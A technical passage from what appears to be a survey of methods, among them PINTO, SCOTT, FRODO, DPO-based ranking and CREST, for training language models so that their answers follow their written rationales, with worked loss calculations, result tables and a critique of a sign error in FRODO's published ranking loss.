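Z(x) would take a great deal of computation, because it sums over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only that difference. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, including the reference model in the loss thus builds in the penalty for moving away from that model, without a separate term.

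Suppose the reference model gives the rationale about the sea and the forge a log-probability of −40 and the counterfactual one −42. Before training, the model equals the reference, so both scores are zero and the loss is 0.69, regardless of which rationale was more likely. Training then moves the log-probabilities to −38 and −46. With β at 0.25, the value Paul and colleagues used, the gap between the scores is 0.25 × (2 + 4) = 1.5 and the loss is 0.20. The gap and the loss would be the same if the log-probabilities had moved to −42 and −50, although both rationales would have become less likely, so the reference model does not prevent displacement.

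The gradient with respect to the preferred response's log-probability is −βσ(s₂ − s₁), so pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order have more influence on the update. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model could degenerate when they removed this weighting.

### Four comparisons

The formulas don't specify what the two scores measure. Four comparisons are relevant to rationales and answers, and a low loss means something different in each.

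| Comparison | In the example, should be higher | Should be lower | Penalises | Leaves free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer under two rationales | "no" after the supporting rationale | "no" after the counterfactual rationale | An answer that stays as likely when the rationale changes | Which answer is most likely after either rationale |
| Two answers under one rationale | "no" after the supporting rationale | "yes" after the same rationale | An answer that contradicts the rationale | Whether the answer came from the rationale or the question |
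| Two rationales for one question | The supporting rationale | The counterfactual rationale | Writing the rationale for the wrong answer | Which answer follows the rationale |
| One reply ("Yes") under two prompts | "Yes" when asked if "no" is correct | "Yes" when asked if "yes" is correct | Endorsing answers in a different order from the one in which the model would generate them | How many answers the model endorses, and what any rationale contains |

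The first comparison is closest to the indirect effect. If a model ignores its rationale, the gap is zero, so the loss is 1 (hinge, with margin 1) or 0.69 (logistic), however accurate the model is. Paul and colleagues use this comparison to train the reader in their system, FRODO. Like the indirect effect, the comparison doesn't distinguish a model that follows the reasoning from one that copies the last line.

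If every training rationale supports the correct answer, a model can learn to rank two answers under one rationale from the question alone, even though this comparison looks like a more direct test of consistency. Including the counterfactual rationale with the preference reversed stops this shortcut from working. A model that ignores the rationale has the same gap d between "no" and "yes" under both rationales, so its combined logistic loss is −log σ(d) − log σ(−d), which is at least about 1.39, or 0.69 per pair.

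For a yes/no question, this comparison may also add nothing to ordinary fine-tuning. If "no" has probability p and "yes" has probability 1 − p, then σ(log p − log(1 − p)) = p, so the logistic ranking loss is −log p, the cross-entropy. The two losses differ only when other answers are possible. The ranking loss then compares just the two answers in the pair, so probability can shift to the others, as it did in the experiments by Razin and colleagues.

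A ranking loss that compares two rationales for the same question trains how the model writes rationales. If the score covers only the rationale, the loss can fall almost to zero while the model still answers "yes" after a rationale for "no". This comparison improves consistency only if the model's answer already tends to follow its rationale.

The fourth comparison concerns a model's judgement of its answers. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to give "Yes" a higher probability for proposed answers that it is more likely to generate. The results show the shift problem, which arises because the loss depends only on order. On trivia questions where all the proposed answers were correct, the correlation between generating and endorsing answers rose from 13.0 to 70.0 (out of 100) for Llama-3.2-3B, but the share of answers it endorsed fell from 100% to 5%.

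### Choosing the score

The score can be a log-probability or a logit, the raw number that a model computes for each token before converting these numbers to probabilities. The log-probability of a token is its logit minus a normalising term:

log P(token) = logit(token) − log(sum of e^logit over all tokens)

Logits and log-probabilities give the same gap between two answers that follow the same rationale, because the normalising term is the same for both and cancels. It doesn't cancel when the loss compares one answer under two rationales. A model could add 1 to every logit after the supporting rationale, which would leave all its probabilities unchanged but increase the gap between the two logits for "no" by 1. If that gap had started at 0.2, the hinge loss would fall from 0.8 to zero. Paul and colleagues use logits, so their ranking loss alone doesn't rule this out, although the cross-entropy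 terms they train with it do depend on probabilities. Log-probabilities seem safer for this comparison.

To score a whole rationale, the designer must also decide whether to add or average the log-probabilities of its tokens. A rationale of 20 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.5 has a sum of −10, while one of 60 tokens with an average of −0.4 has a sum of −24. The shorter rationale has the higher sum but the lower average, so adding favours short rationales regardless of their content. Alignment fine-tuning uses the average. DPO uses sums but subtracts the reference model's log-probability, which removes the part of the length effect that the trained model and the reference model share.

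Averaging also changes the scale of a gap. For two 60-token rationales, a gap of 1 between the averages equals a gap of 60 between the sums, so a margin that suits one-token answers is very large for averaged rationales.

### Choosing the negatives

The negative is the text whose score should be lower, or the rationale that comes before it. Paul and colleagues had a language model write two counterfactual rationales for each training question. They also used irrelevant rationales as negatives for the writer, but not for the reader. In alignment fine-tuning, Wang and colleagues sampled six rationales per question from the fine-tuned model itself and used those that led to a wrong answer as negatives. These resemble the model's actual mistakes, but the method assumes that a rationale is good whenever its answer is correct. Because the negatives can also be mostly sound, the method limits how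 far training lowers their scores.

A model learns little from negatives that are too easy. Bailleux and colleagues paired human explanations with template-generated ones at four lower levels of quality. For a sentence about a man playing guitar on stage, the lowest-level explanation was a remark about penguin migration and umbrellas. Four models ranked the test explanations perfectly, but they may only have learned to recognise the templates. The researchers acknowledge that templates may not cover the variety of errors in real explanations.

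Negatives that are too similar to the preferred response cause a different problem, a drop in the preferred response's probability. Razin and colleagues trained models on groups of 512 pairs and found that the drop was larger when the model's internal representations of the two responses were more alike. Their similarity measure has the same form as the expression for the change in s₁ above, an inner product minus a squared length, but uses internal representations instead of gradients. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the drop.

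The most informative counterfactual rationales differ from the supporting rationale only in the steps that change the conclusion, because a model can't then tell the two apart by topic or style. But these pairs may also be the most likely to cause displacement. The finding about edits suggests this risk may be smaller than it seems, since texts that share most of their words need not have similar representations.

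Razin and colleagues also compared two remedies while training models to refuse unsafe requests. Both responses were refusals in over 70% of the pairs, and training on all the pairs reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Adding a cross-entropy term prevented the drop. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses produced an even higher refusal rate. Their task did not involve rationales, but the result suggests that a cross-entropy term is not a substitute for well-chosen pairs.

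### Margin, weight and reference model

When the loss compares log-probabilities, the margin sets a minimum ratio between the probabilities. A margin of 1 means that "no" must be at least 2.7 times as probable after the supporting rationale as after the counterfactual one. Since a probability can't exceed 1, "no" can then have a probability of at most 0.37 after the counterfactual rationale. On a yes/no question with a margin above 0.69 (the logarithm of 2), the hinge loss can reach zero only if the model stops favouring "no" after the counterfactual rationale. With a smaller margin, the loss can reach zero even if the model still favours "no", but with less confidence.

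Larger margins make the model depend more on whatever rationale it receives. If "no" has a probability of 0.90 after the supporting rationale, a margin of 3 requires that probability to fall below 0.05 after the counterfactual one. If the counterfactual rationale contains a falsehood that the model could have detected, this in effect trains the model to believe the falsehood.

The logistic loss has no margin, but multiplying the gap by a constant β has a similar effect. With β at 0.25, a gap has to be four times as wide to give the same loss as with β at 1. A designer can also set a minimum gap when selecting the training pairs. Rodriguez and colleagues kept only pairs whose generation log-probabilities differed by at least a set amount, usually 2.5. Preliminary tests without a minimum gave lower correlations and accuracy, probably because the order of nearly equal scores is mostly noise.

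λ sets the weight of the ranking loss relative to cross-entropy. If it is too small, the model can keep its shortcut, which already gives a low cross-entropy, while the ranking loss stays constant. If it is too large, displacement can return. The right value depends on the other choices. For example, averaging a rationale's log-probabilities over 60 tokens instead of summing them makes the gradient of its score 60 times smaller, so the same λ has a very different effect.

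A reference model makes the loss depend on how much the gap has changed since the start of training. This is useful for comparing two rationales of different lengths, but less so for consistency, where the gap itself matters. If a model already relies on its rationale for one question and ignores it for another, DPO's score begins at zero for both. DPO's derivation also doesn't apply when the same answer is scored after two different rationales, because each rationale is part of a different prompt and the two Z terms don't cancel.

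Rodriguez and colleagues tried adding a reference model for comparisons across prompts and judged the overall effect neutral to negative. On trivia questions, however, the reference model raised Gemma-2-2B's correlation from 56.8 to 67.5 and its score on a measure of generating correct answers from 44.5 to 86.0. A reference model may therefore help most where ranking alone would badly damage the model.

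For DPO, Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the supervised fine-tuned model that produced the response pairs as the reference. If that model is unavailable, they fine-tune a model on the preferred responses and use it instead, so that the reference is closer to the source of the data.

### Updating the writer or the reader

In a pipeline, the designer can train each model on a different comparison. Paul and colleagues train the writer with DPO on two rationales for one question, and the reader with the hinge loss on one answer under two rationales. Training the reader can't improve a bad rationale, and a reader that relies more on the rationale will also follow the writer's mistakes. Training the writer reduces those mistakes, but the reader's answer may still not depend on the rationale.

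The rationales used to train the reader also need to resemble the ones it will receive later. If a large model wrote the training rationales and a small model writes the later ones, a low ranking loss on the large model's rationales is only indirect evidence that the loss will be low on the small model's.

When the same model writes both the rationale and the answer, a loss on the answer also changes the weights that produce the rationale. Even if the loss is computed only on the answer's tokens, so that no term directly rewards or penalises the rationale, the model's later rationales may change.

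## Training the answer to follow the rationale

One way to stop a model from ignoring its rationale is to change the rationale and the target together during training, so that the question alone no longer predicts the target. PINTO (2022) and SCOTT (2023) do this with cross-entropy losses. FRODO (Paul et al., 2024) adds a ranking loss.

### PINTO: less confidence after a damaged rationale

In *PINTO*, Wang, Chan and colleagues (2022) use one model to write rationales and a second to read them and choose an answer. The writer is GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters, and the reader is T5-base, which has 220 million. They do not train the writer, but give it seven worked examples and ask for a separate rationale for each answer option. They do this because a single rationale often reveals one of the options, which leaves the reader only to recover the writer's choice.

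The reader scores each option by the average log-probability of its tokens, given the question, the list of options and the rationale for that option. A softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum, turns them into probabilities that add up to one. The main loss is the usual cross-entropy on the correct option. Wang and colleagues add a second loss, which they call counterfactual regularisation:

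regularisation loss = −sum over options a of Q′(a) × log P(a | question, options, damaged rationales)

Q′(a) = (1 − ε) × Q(a) + ε / number of options

Q(a) is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, and ε is between 0 and 1. The method damages the rationales by either hiding them completely from the reader or replacing 30% of their tokens at random.

With five options and an ε of 0.5 (an invented value), the target is 0.6 for the correct option and 0.1 for each of the others. The reader learns to be less confident when it has no usable rationale. But the correct option has the highest target for any ε, so this loss never trains the reader to change its answer.

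The table compares PINTO with the same pipeline trained without the second loss. OpenBookQA and QASC are sets of science questions, with four options per question in OpenBookQA and eight in QASC.

| | Accuracy with no rationales | Accuracy without second loss | Accuracy, PINTO | LAS without second loss | LAS, PINTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 58.7 | 59.5 | 61.7 | 18.8 | 24.2 |
| StrategyQA | 58.1 | 57.1 | 60.9 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
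| OpenBookQA | 55.9 | 56.7 | 58.9 | 17.0 | 18.0 |
| QASC | 35.6 | 37.5 | 37.8 | 37.9 | 39.0 |

Both measures improved on all four datasets, but LAS rose substantially only on CommonsenseQA. When Wang and colleagues damaged the rationales only by hiding them, without replacing tokens, LAS was lower than with the ordinary pipeline on every dataset except StrategyQA. This may be because the reader learns to answer from the question alone when the rationale is hidden but the target still favours the correct answer.

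The PINTO paper also tested the reader with rationales that the writer had produced for a random other question with the same options. Accuracy fell by 2.6 points on CommonsenseQA, compared with 0.9 without the second loss. The drop is small because the rationales had raised accuracy by only about three points. With the wrong rationales, PINTO's accuracy was about 59%, almost the same as that of a reader with no rationales.

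### SCOTT: a different answer for a different rationale

SCOTT, from the same first author, does train the model to change its answer. A single student model, T5-3B, learns to write a rationale and then an answer from the rationales of a larger teacher, again GPT-NeoX. Wang and colleagues first had to improve the teacher. They found that 37% of 100 sampled GPT-3 rationales did not justify the answer, and a student trained on such pairs also learns to write rationales that may not justify its answers.

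Their solution, contrastive decoding, changes how the teacher picks each token. It picks the token with the highest value of

log P(token | correct answer) + log (P(token | correct answer) / P(token | wrong answer))

where both probabilities also depend on the question and the rationale so far. The second term favours tokens that become more likely when the teacher's prompt contains the correct answer instead of a wrong one. One question asks whether the paper of the United States Constitution would offend PETA, an animal-rights group. With ordinary decoding, the teacher wrote that the Constitution protects the rights of animals and that PETA would therefore be offended. With contrastive decoding, it wrote that PETA opposes the use of animal products and that the Constitution is written on one. Human judges found that 63% of the contrastive rationales supported the answer, up from 48%.

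To get a counterfactual rationale, Wang and colleagues give the teacher a wrong answer as if it were correct. The student then reads this rationale and has to produce the wrong answer:

counterfactual loss = −log P(wrong answer | question, rationale for the wrong answer)

For the question about Poseidon and Vulcan, the student would have to answer "no" after the rationale about the sea and the forge and "yes" after the counterfactual one. A student that uses only the question can't do both. The total loss is the sum of the counterfactual term and the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the correct rationale and answer. The counterfactual term covers only the answer's tokens, so it doesn't directly train the student to write rationales for wrong answers.

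Wang and colleagues put the keyword "Factual" or "Counterfactual" at the start of both the input and the output to avoid confusing the student. This creates a loophole, because a student could learn to follow the rationale after "Counterfactual" but still take the shortcut after "Factual", and both losses would be low.

Their results suggest that students did not fully exploit this loophole. The counterfactual loss raised LAS on four datasets and left accuracy about the same. Students trained with it also lost more accuracy when half of the rationale's tokens were random, and gained more when they received better rationales from the teacher. The gain is weaker evidence than the drop because the teacher wrote the better rationales with the correct answer in its prompt, so the student may have copied the answer from them.

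Larger students were more accurate but had lower LAS, which Wang and colleagues attribute to their greater ability to answer without the rationale. The counterfactual loss helped at every size tested, but the trend suggests that models become more likely to ignore the rationale as they improve.

### FRODO: two trained models and three losses

FRODO is also a pipeline, but Paul and colleagues train both the writer and the reader. They took the supporting rationales from GPT-3 and kept only questions that GPT-3.5 had answered correctly. For the counterfactual rationales, they gave a language model the question, its correct answer and two worked examples, and asked for counterfactual steps. Their example is the Poseidon question, for which the counterfactual rationale calls Vulcan the god of the sea. Unlike the invented rationale about festivals and ruling families, this one uses a falsehood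 to support "yes".

Some supporting rationales don't support the accepted answer. Paul and colleagues print an example from QASC that asks what type of water formation clouds form. The accepted answer is "beads", but GPT-3's rationale explains how rain forms, and "rain" is also an option. If the filter let this example through, the cross-entropy loss would train the reader to ignore the rationale.

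The writer first learns to reproduce the supporting rationales through supervised fine-tuning. DPO then trains it to prefer them to counterfactual and irrelevant ones. For StrategyQA, there were 5,492 rationales of each kind.

The reader trains on a weighted sum of three losses, shown here for the Poseidon question:

cross-entropy loss = −log P("no" | question, supporting rationale)

counterfactual loss = −log P("yes" | question, counterfactual rationale)

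ranking loss = max(0, 1 − (score of "no" after the supporting rationale − score of "no" after the counterfactual rationale))

The counterfactual loss is nearly the same as SCOTT's but omits the keyword. The table shows the three losses for three invented readers, using log-probabilities as scores.

| Reader | "No" after the supporting rationale | "No" after the counterfactual one | Cross-entropy | Counterfactual loss | Ranking loss |
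|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the rationale | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| Becomes unsure | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| Follows the rationale | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

Cross-entropy can't distinguish these readers, while the other two losses rank them in the same order. Those two losses have similar effects on a yes/no question, since raising the probability of "yes" after the counterfactual rationale also lowers that of "no". They differ more when there are several options, because the counterfactual loss specifies which wrong option should become likely, while the ranking loss only requires the correct option to score lower than it did after the supporting rationale. The ranking loss also stops once the gap between those two scores reaches 1, but the counterfactual loss keeps raising the wrong option's probability.

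### Results and ablations

Paul and colleagues tested FRODO on StrategyQA, OpenBookQA, QASC and QuaRel, a set of two-option questions about relationships such as how roughness affects heat. The baseline below is a pipeline whose writer and reader were both trained with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The accuracies are for T5-large (770 million parameters) and are averages calculated from the results for each of the four datasets. The indirect effects are for T5-3B and were measured by replacing the rationale with a counterfactual one generated by GPT-4.

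| | Average accuracy | Indirect effect, StrategyQA | Indirect effect, QuaRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 66.6 | 32.2 | 29.2 |
| FRODO | 71.6 | 39.9 | 31.2 |
| FRODO without DPO for the writer | 69.7 | – | – |
| FRODO without the counterfactual loss | 68.5 | 34.6 | 28.7 |
| FRODO without the ranking loss | 68.8 | 36.2 | 30.6 |

Removing the ranking loss lowered accuracy by 2.8 points on average and by at least 2 points on every dataset. It also lowered the indirect effect by 3.7 points on StrategyQA, but by only 0.6 on QuaRel, which could easily be noise. Removing the counterfactual loss lowered all three measures by more, and on QuaRel it left the indirect effect slightly below the baseline's. The counterfactual loss, which is simpler and which Wang and colleagues had already used in SCOTT, therefore seems to contribute more than the ranking loss.

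FRODO's higher indirect effects are weaker evidence of reliance on the rationale than they appear, because a more accurate model has more correct answers to lose. In the main results for T5-3B on StrategyQA, FRODO was 82.1% accurate and the baseline 65.1%. If the models had the same accuracies before the rationale was replaced in the indirect-effect tests, replacing it would have removed 49% of each model's correct answers. The same calculation for QuaRel gives 33% for FRODO and 35% for the baseline. This check is rough because the indirect-effect tests used GPT-4's rationales and the main results used the writer's, so the starting accuracies may have differed. Still, FRODO's reader may not depend on its rationale any more than the baseline's does.

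Copying may also make the comparison harder to interpret. The baseline is the fine-tuned model that learned to copy answers from its rationales, and FRODO's losses reward copying too. The rationales often contain the answer. For example, one supporting rationale for a QuaRel question about soapbox cars ends by restating the correct option almost word for word.

The accuracy gains hold across models, although their size varies.

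| | Baseline, average accuracy | FRODO, average accuracy | Smallest gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large | 66.6 | 71.6 | 4.7 (OpenBookQA) | 5.7 (QuaRel) |
| T5-3B | 73.7 | 82.9 | 3.9 (QASC) | 17.0 (StrategyQA) |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 66.3 | 72.5 | 2.1 (StrategyQA) | 8.8 (QASC) |
| Mistral-7B | 75.7 | 79.3 | 1.4 (OpenBookQA) | 7.4 (QuaRel) |

T5-3B's 17-point gain on StrategyQA is an outlier. No other model gained more than 5 points on that dataset, and the gain puts T5-3B 12 points above GPT-3.5. On GSM8K's math problems, FRODO raised LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy from 17.8% to 21.1% and Mistral-7B's from 40.4% to 44.6%.

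Paul and colleagues also list SCOTT with T5-3B at 61.5% on StrategyQA and 65.0% on QASC, both below their own baseline (65.1% and 72.0%). But SCOTT's teacher was much smaller than GPT-3, so the comparison reflects the quality of the rationales as well as the losses. FRODO had a higher LAS than SCOTT on StrategyQA, which Paul and colleagues attribute to training the writer with DPO.

### The sign of the ranking loss

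The ranking loss above has the corrected sign. In full, the printed formula is

printed loss = max(0, t × IE + m)

where IE is the gap between the two scores for the correct answer, t is a label that indicates which score should be higher, and m is the margin. In their preprint of February 2024, Paul and colleagues don't give values for t and m, so the formula would be correct if t were −1. The version that Paul and colleagues published in November 2024, in the Findings of EMNLP (a conference on language processing), has the same formula but sets both t and m to 1.

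With these values, the reader that follows its rationale in the earlier table would have a printed loss of 3.94 instead of zero, because its gap is 2.94. The reader that ignores its rationale would have a loss of only 1. To reach zero, a reader would have to score "no" at least 1 lower after the rationale for "no" than after the rationale for "yes".

The ablation suggests that the experiments used the intended sign. Removing the ranking loss lowered the indirect effect on both datasets, whereas removing a loss that shrinks the gap should have raised it. The mistake is also easy to make. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has a built-in margin-ranking loss that takes the same label and margin, but its formula has a minus sign before the label. Someone who used the built-in function and then wrote the formula from memory could have dropped the minus sign.

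Still, this evidence is indirect, and only the training code can settle the question. Paul and colleagues say their code is public. Anyone who implements the loss from the formula alone should subtract the gap.

### Obedience to a false rationale

The main objection to this kind of training is that it rewards a reader for following any rationale, including a false one. Suppose a reader knows that Vulcan is the god of fire. When it reads that he is the god of the sea, it could reasonably keep its answer of "no" or become unsure. In the table of invented readers, the one that keeps its answer has a counterfactual loss of 3.00, the one that becomes unsure has a loss of 0.69, and the one that accepts the falsehood and answers "yes" has a loss of 0.05. The losses don't show whether a reader rejected a false premise or never used the rationale.

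The indirect effect has the same bias, so it can't settle the objection. GPT-4, for example, scored low on GSM8K because it corrected altered steps. FRODO's accuracy rose on all four datasets, which is better evidence that following the rationale does limited harm. But in those tests the rationales came from FRODO's own rationale model, which is trained to generate correct ones.

This is also the best reply to the objection, because the reader can safely trust the rationales if a separate model learns to supply good ones. The ablation gives this reply some support, since accuracy fell by almost 2 points without DPO for the writer. Paul and colleagues also inspected 100 rationales by hand. On QuaRel, 77% were relevant with DPO and 74% with supervised fine-tuning alone, compared with 59% and 54% on OpenBookQA. Differences this small could be due to chance in a sample of 100. Even with DPO,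 about a quarter of the rationales the reader received on QuaRel were irrelevant, as were about two-fifths on OpenBookQA.

How much this matters depends on what the reader does with bad rationales. Let p be the share of rationales that support the correct answer, g the gain in accuracy on those questions when the reader becomes more obedient, and h the loss in accuracy on the rest. Then

change in accuracy = p × g − (1 − p) × h

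If relevance is a rough estimate of p, following the rationale improves accuracy on QuaRel as long as h is less than about 3.3 times g. On OpenBookQA, h must be less than about 1.4 times g. The positive overall results imply that the gains outweighed any losses on these datasets, but we can't tell from an average how large the losses were. The same reader could become less accurate with a weaker writer, or on questions where the writer is often wrong.

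Two examples from Paul and colleagues show that a correct answer can accompany a poor rationale. One question is whether the Illuminati card game is still popular, and the accepted answer is "false". The rationale from FRODO's writer was that the game was discontinued in the 1990s, and the reader answered "false". But the human-written rationale mentions a 2007 edition, so the reader seems to have reached the right answer from a false statement. The other question is whether a kitten's claws generate more heat on carpet or on skin. The writer's rationale was only that scratching a surface generates heat. This supports neither option, so the reader must have chosen the correct one by using the question or by chance.

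Another defence of obedience is that it makes mistakes easier to find and fix. If the answer depends on the rationale, a person who spots the false statement about Vulcan can correct it and expect the answer to change. The experiments in *SCOTT* support this, since the counterfactual loss increased the benefit of better rationales. However, someone has to check the rationales, and they may miss a plausible falsehood.

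The earlier methods avoid part of the problem. PINTO's reader compares rationales for all the options, so it can't follow every one of them, and its second loss only trains it to be less confident when a rationale is damaged. SCOTT's keyword marks the counterfactual rationale as hypothetical, so training the model to answer "yes" is closer to teaching it to follow an instruction than to teaching it that Vulcan rules the sea. But the keyword also creates the loophole, because the more clearly a model separates the hypothetical case from the ordinary one, the less likely it is to follow its rationale in the ordinary case too.

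These experiments do not show whether a reader can learn to follow sound rationales and reject unsound ones. A direct test would divide the questions by whether the writer's rationale is sound and report accuracy on each part before and after training. It would also include rationales with errors that the reader can detect, and count an explicit correction as a success. Training could similarly use counterfactual rationales without falsehoods for the ranking loss and false ones as examples to correct. Sorting the counterfactual rationales would be difficult because a model writes them and nobody checks each one.

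### Small models and later work

All three methods date from 2022 to 2024, and the models they trained had between 220 million and 7 billion parameters. The rationales were a few sentences long, and the answers were mostly short options. Current reasoning models are far more capable and write much longer rationales, in which they may correct an early mistake later. It is harder to write a convincing counterfactual version of a long rationale, and a single comparison at the answer provides little information about which of the rationale's many steps matter.

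It is unclear whether using a larger model would help or hurt. SCOTT's larger students relied less on their rationales, and a model that can answer correctly without a rationale gains little from using one. But a larger model is better at detecting false premises, so training it to accept them would waste a more valuable ability.

Counterfactual simulation training, a method from 2026, changes the rationale instead of making the answer follow it. According to OpenTrain, a site that summarises AI papers, the method outperformed prompting, and using a language model to rewrite unfaithful rationales was five times as efficient as reinforcement learning alone. Larger models did not start with more faithful rationales, but they benefited more from the training. This avoids the obedience problem because a model can keep a correct answer while learning to explain it better.

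## Ranking whole rationales against each other

Another approach is to train the model to write better rationales, as FRODO does by training its writer with DPO. These methods rank two or more rationales for the same question and raise the probability of the better ones relative to the worse ones. The ranking can be based on whether the answer is correct, how good the explanation is or whether the rationale supports the answer given, and these criteria can conflict.

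One CommonsenseQA question asks what you need a connection to in order to share files with someone. The options are a freeway, radio, wires, a computer network and an electrical circuit, and the correct answer is "computer network". Here are three invented responses:

| Response | Rationale | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | A computer network lets computers exchange files. | computer network |
| Mismatched | Wires join computers together, so sharing files takes wires. | computer network |
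| Wrong | Wires join computers together, so sharing files takes wires. | wires |

The mismatched response ranks above the wrong one if correctness takes priority, and below it if the rationale's support for the answer does. A judge who reads only the rationales can't rank the two responses, because their rationales are identical.

Training on the first of these orders does direct harm. The mismatched and wrong responses share a rationale, so its log-probability cancels out of the comparison. This leaves

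gap = log P("computer network" | question, rationale for wires) − log P("wires" | question, rationale for wires)

A ranking loss widens this gap, so the model learns to contradict its rationale. Such pairs should be uncommon, though. In the multilingual experiments described earlier, about 1% of Qwen3-32B's English responses were correct but inconsistent, and Zhu and colleagues describe answers that contradict the reasoning as rare among the 100 errors they examined.

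### Alignment fine-tuning and its constraint

Alignment fine-tuning, from 2023, is an early method that ranks rationales that reach correct answers above those that don't. Wang and colleagues designed it after finding that ordinary fine-tuning leaves models poor at telling right rationales from wrong ones. On questions from the training data, four LLaMA models gave the right rationale a higher average log-probability than the wrong one only about 71% of the time on GSM8K and 62% on a version of CommonsenseQA, compared with 50% for guessing.

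A ranking loss corrected the scores but damaged the model. The table shows results on GSM8K for LLaMA-7B, trained on eight rationales per question ranked by ChatGPT's ratings.

| Training | Pairs in the right order | Perplexity of right rationales | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 68.7% | 1.60 | 20.8% |
| With ranking loss, no constraint | 88.9% | 7.81 | 7.0% |
| With ranking loss and constraint | 81.4% | 1.37 | 26.1% |

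Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is. A value of 1.60 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.63, and 7.81 to about 0.13. The model without a constraint ranked rationales best but wrote the worst ones. On a problem about melting crayons into muffins, its output broke down into repeated fragments of a calculation.

This is another case of likelihood displacement. A rejected rationale may contain only one wrong step, so lowering its probability without limit also lowers the probability of the ordinary sentences and sums that correct rationales contain. Weakening the loss did not solve the problem. RRHF, an earlier ranking method that Wang and colleagues also tested, stops penalizing a pair once it is in the right order, but it still cut accuracy to 7.5%. Reducing the weight of the ranking loss to a tenth gave 18.8%, still below ordinary fine-tuning.

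Wang and colleagues tried two constraints. The detached constraint treats the rejected scores as fixed numbers, so that training only raises the preferred ones. This amounts to fine-tuning on the right rationales, with more weight on those that score low compared with the wrong ones. The boundary constraint, used in the table, lets a rejected score fall only to a floor:

floor = lowest score among the better rationales − β

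Training pushes a rejected score down if it is above the floor and up if it is below. Suppose the lowest preferred score averages −0.40 per token and β is 0.15, a common setting in these experiments. The floor is then −0.55. Each token of a rejected rationale at the floor is only slightly less likely, but over 60 tokens the difference adds up to 9, which makes the whole rationale about 8,000 times less likely than the preferred one.

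When rationales were ranked only by whether their answers were correct, the better of the two constraints raised average accuracy by 2.1 to 2.6 points over ordinary fine-tuning. Adding the model's own correct rationales to the training data, without ranking, came within 0.6 points of that result, so most of the gain seems to come from training on more correct rationales. Wang and colleagues did not test whether the rationales supported the answers.

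### CREST: one rationale, several questions

*Self-Training Meets Consistency* (Lee, Sakaguchi and Bak, 2024; published at NAACL 2025) presents CREST, which scores a rationale on follow-up questions as well as on the answer it leads to. A model writes 16 rationales for each multiple-choice question and predicts an answer from each. The answer score is 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. The model then uses the same rationale to answer a follow-up question about each option, which asks whether that option is the correct answer. The follow-up score is the number of these questions the model answers correctly.

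The file-sharing question is one of their examples. These are summaries of five rationales that the model wrote:

| Rationale | Answer | Answer score | Follow-up score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes through four of the options and picks the network because it lets computers exchange data | computer network | 1 | 5 |
| Defines a computer network as a group of connected computers | computer network | 1 | 4 |
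| Notes that a network lets users share files and printers | computer network | 1 | 3 |
| Explains that wires connect you to a network, so you can share files | computer network | 1 | 2 |
| Concludes that sharing files takes wires, because wires connect the computers in a network | wires | 0 | – |

CREST first uses the scores to choose rationales for fine-tuning. It keeps those that lead to the correct answer and to no more than a set number of wrong answers on the follow-up questions. On CommonsenseQA, a limit of two worked best, which removes the fourth rationale above. CREST then uses the scores to build two kinds of pairs for DPO training. In an answer pair, the preferred rationale has a correct answer and the other has a wrong one, which gives four pairs here. In a follow-up pair, both rationales have correct answers and the preferred one has the higher follow-up score, which gives six.

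The table shows accuracy for Llama 3 8B. ReClor contains logic problems from graduate admission exams, and ARC-Challenge contains school science questions.

| Training | ReClor | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rationales with correct answers | 64.4 | 80.7 | 78.5 |
| Filtered rationales | 66.1 | 81.4 | 79.4 |
| Filtered rationales, then DPO (CREST) | 69.5 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| Answers only, no rationales | 77.4 | 80.8 | 80.2 |

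Filtering and DPO each helped on all three datasets. However, a model trained only to output answers scored eight points higher than CREST on ReClor, and with Gemma 7B, answer-only training did best on all three datasets. The gains from filtering and DPO are therefore gains over other models that write rationales, and writing a rationale may still lower accuracy.

Lee and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate rationales from 1 to 5 on 100 ReClor questions. DPO on answer pairs alone raised the correctness rating from 3.28 to 3.41 but lowered the robustness rating, which includes freedom from contradictions, from 2.92 to 2.81. With both kinds of pairs, the ratings were 3.51 for correctness and 2.95 for robustness. This fits the worry that rewarding correct answers lets bad reasoning go unpenalized, though the differences are small for 100 questions.

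### What the follow-up questions catch

The mismatched response from earlier argues for wires but answers "computer network". If the model follows this rationale on the follow-up questions, it wrongly accepts "wires" and rejects "computer network" but gets the other three options right, for a follow-up score of 3. The sound response could score 5, so it would correctly rank higher in a follow-up pair.

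But the filter would keep the mismatched response because it allows two misses. The answer pairs would also still rank it above any response with a wrong answer, whatever its follow-up score. CREST picks the most likely answer after each rationale, so identical rationales can't lead to different answers, but rationales that differ by a few words can.

The follow-up score also has a weakness as a measure, because it partly reflects whether the answer was wrong. Lee and colleagues take it as a sign of quality that rationales with wrong answers score lower. But a model that follows a rationale for one wrong option can score at most 3 out of 5, and about 60% of the rationales with wrong answers on CommonsenseQA scored exactly 3.

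A model that accepts every option, whatever the rationale, scores exactly 1. On ReClor, 19% of Llama 3 8B's rationales with correct answers had this score, as did 47% of Gemma 7B's and 69% of those from Phi-2, a smaller model. For Gemma 7B and Phi-2, the score may partly measure a tendency to accept options. Each prompt also includes the original question, so the model can take the same shortcut as before and answer the follow-up questions without using the rationale.

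Finally, the follow-up questions test support for the correct answer, which is the same as support for the model's answer only when the model is right. CREST never rewards a wrong answer for having a rationale that supports it. This is reasonable for a method meant to improve accuracy, but it means CREST trains consistency only indirectly.

### Score compression

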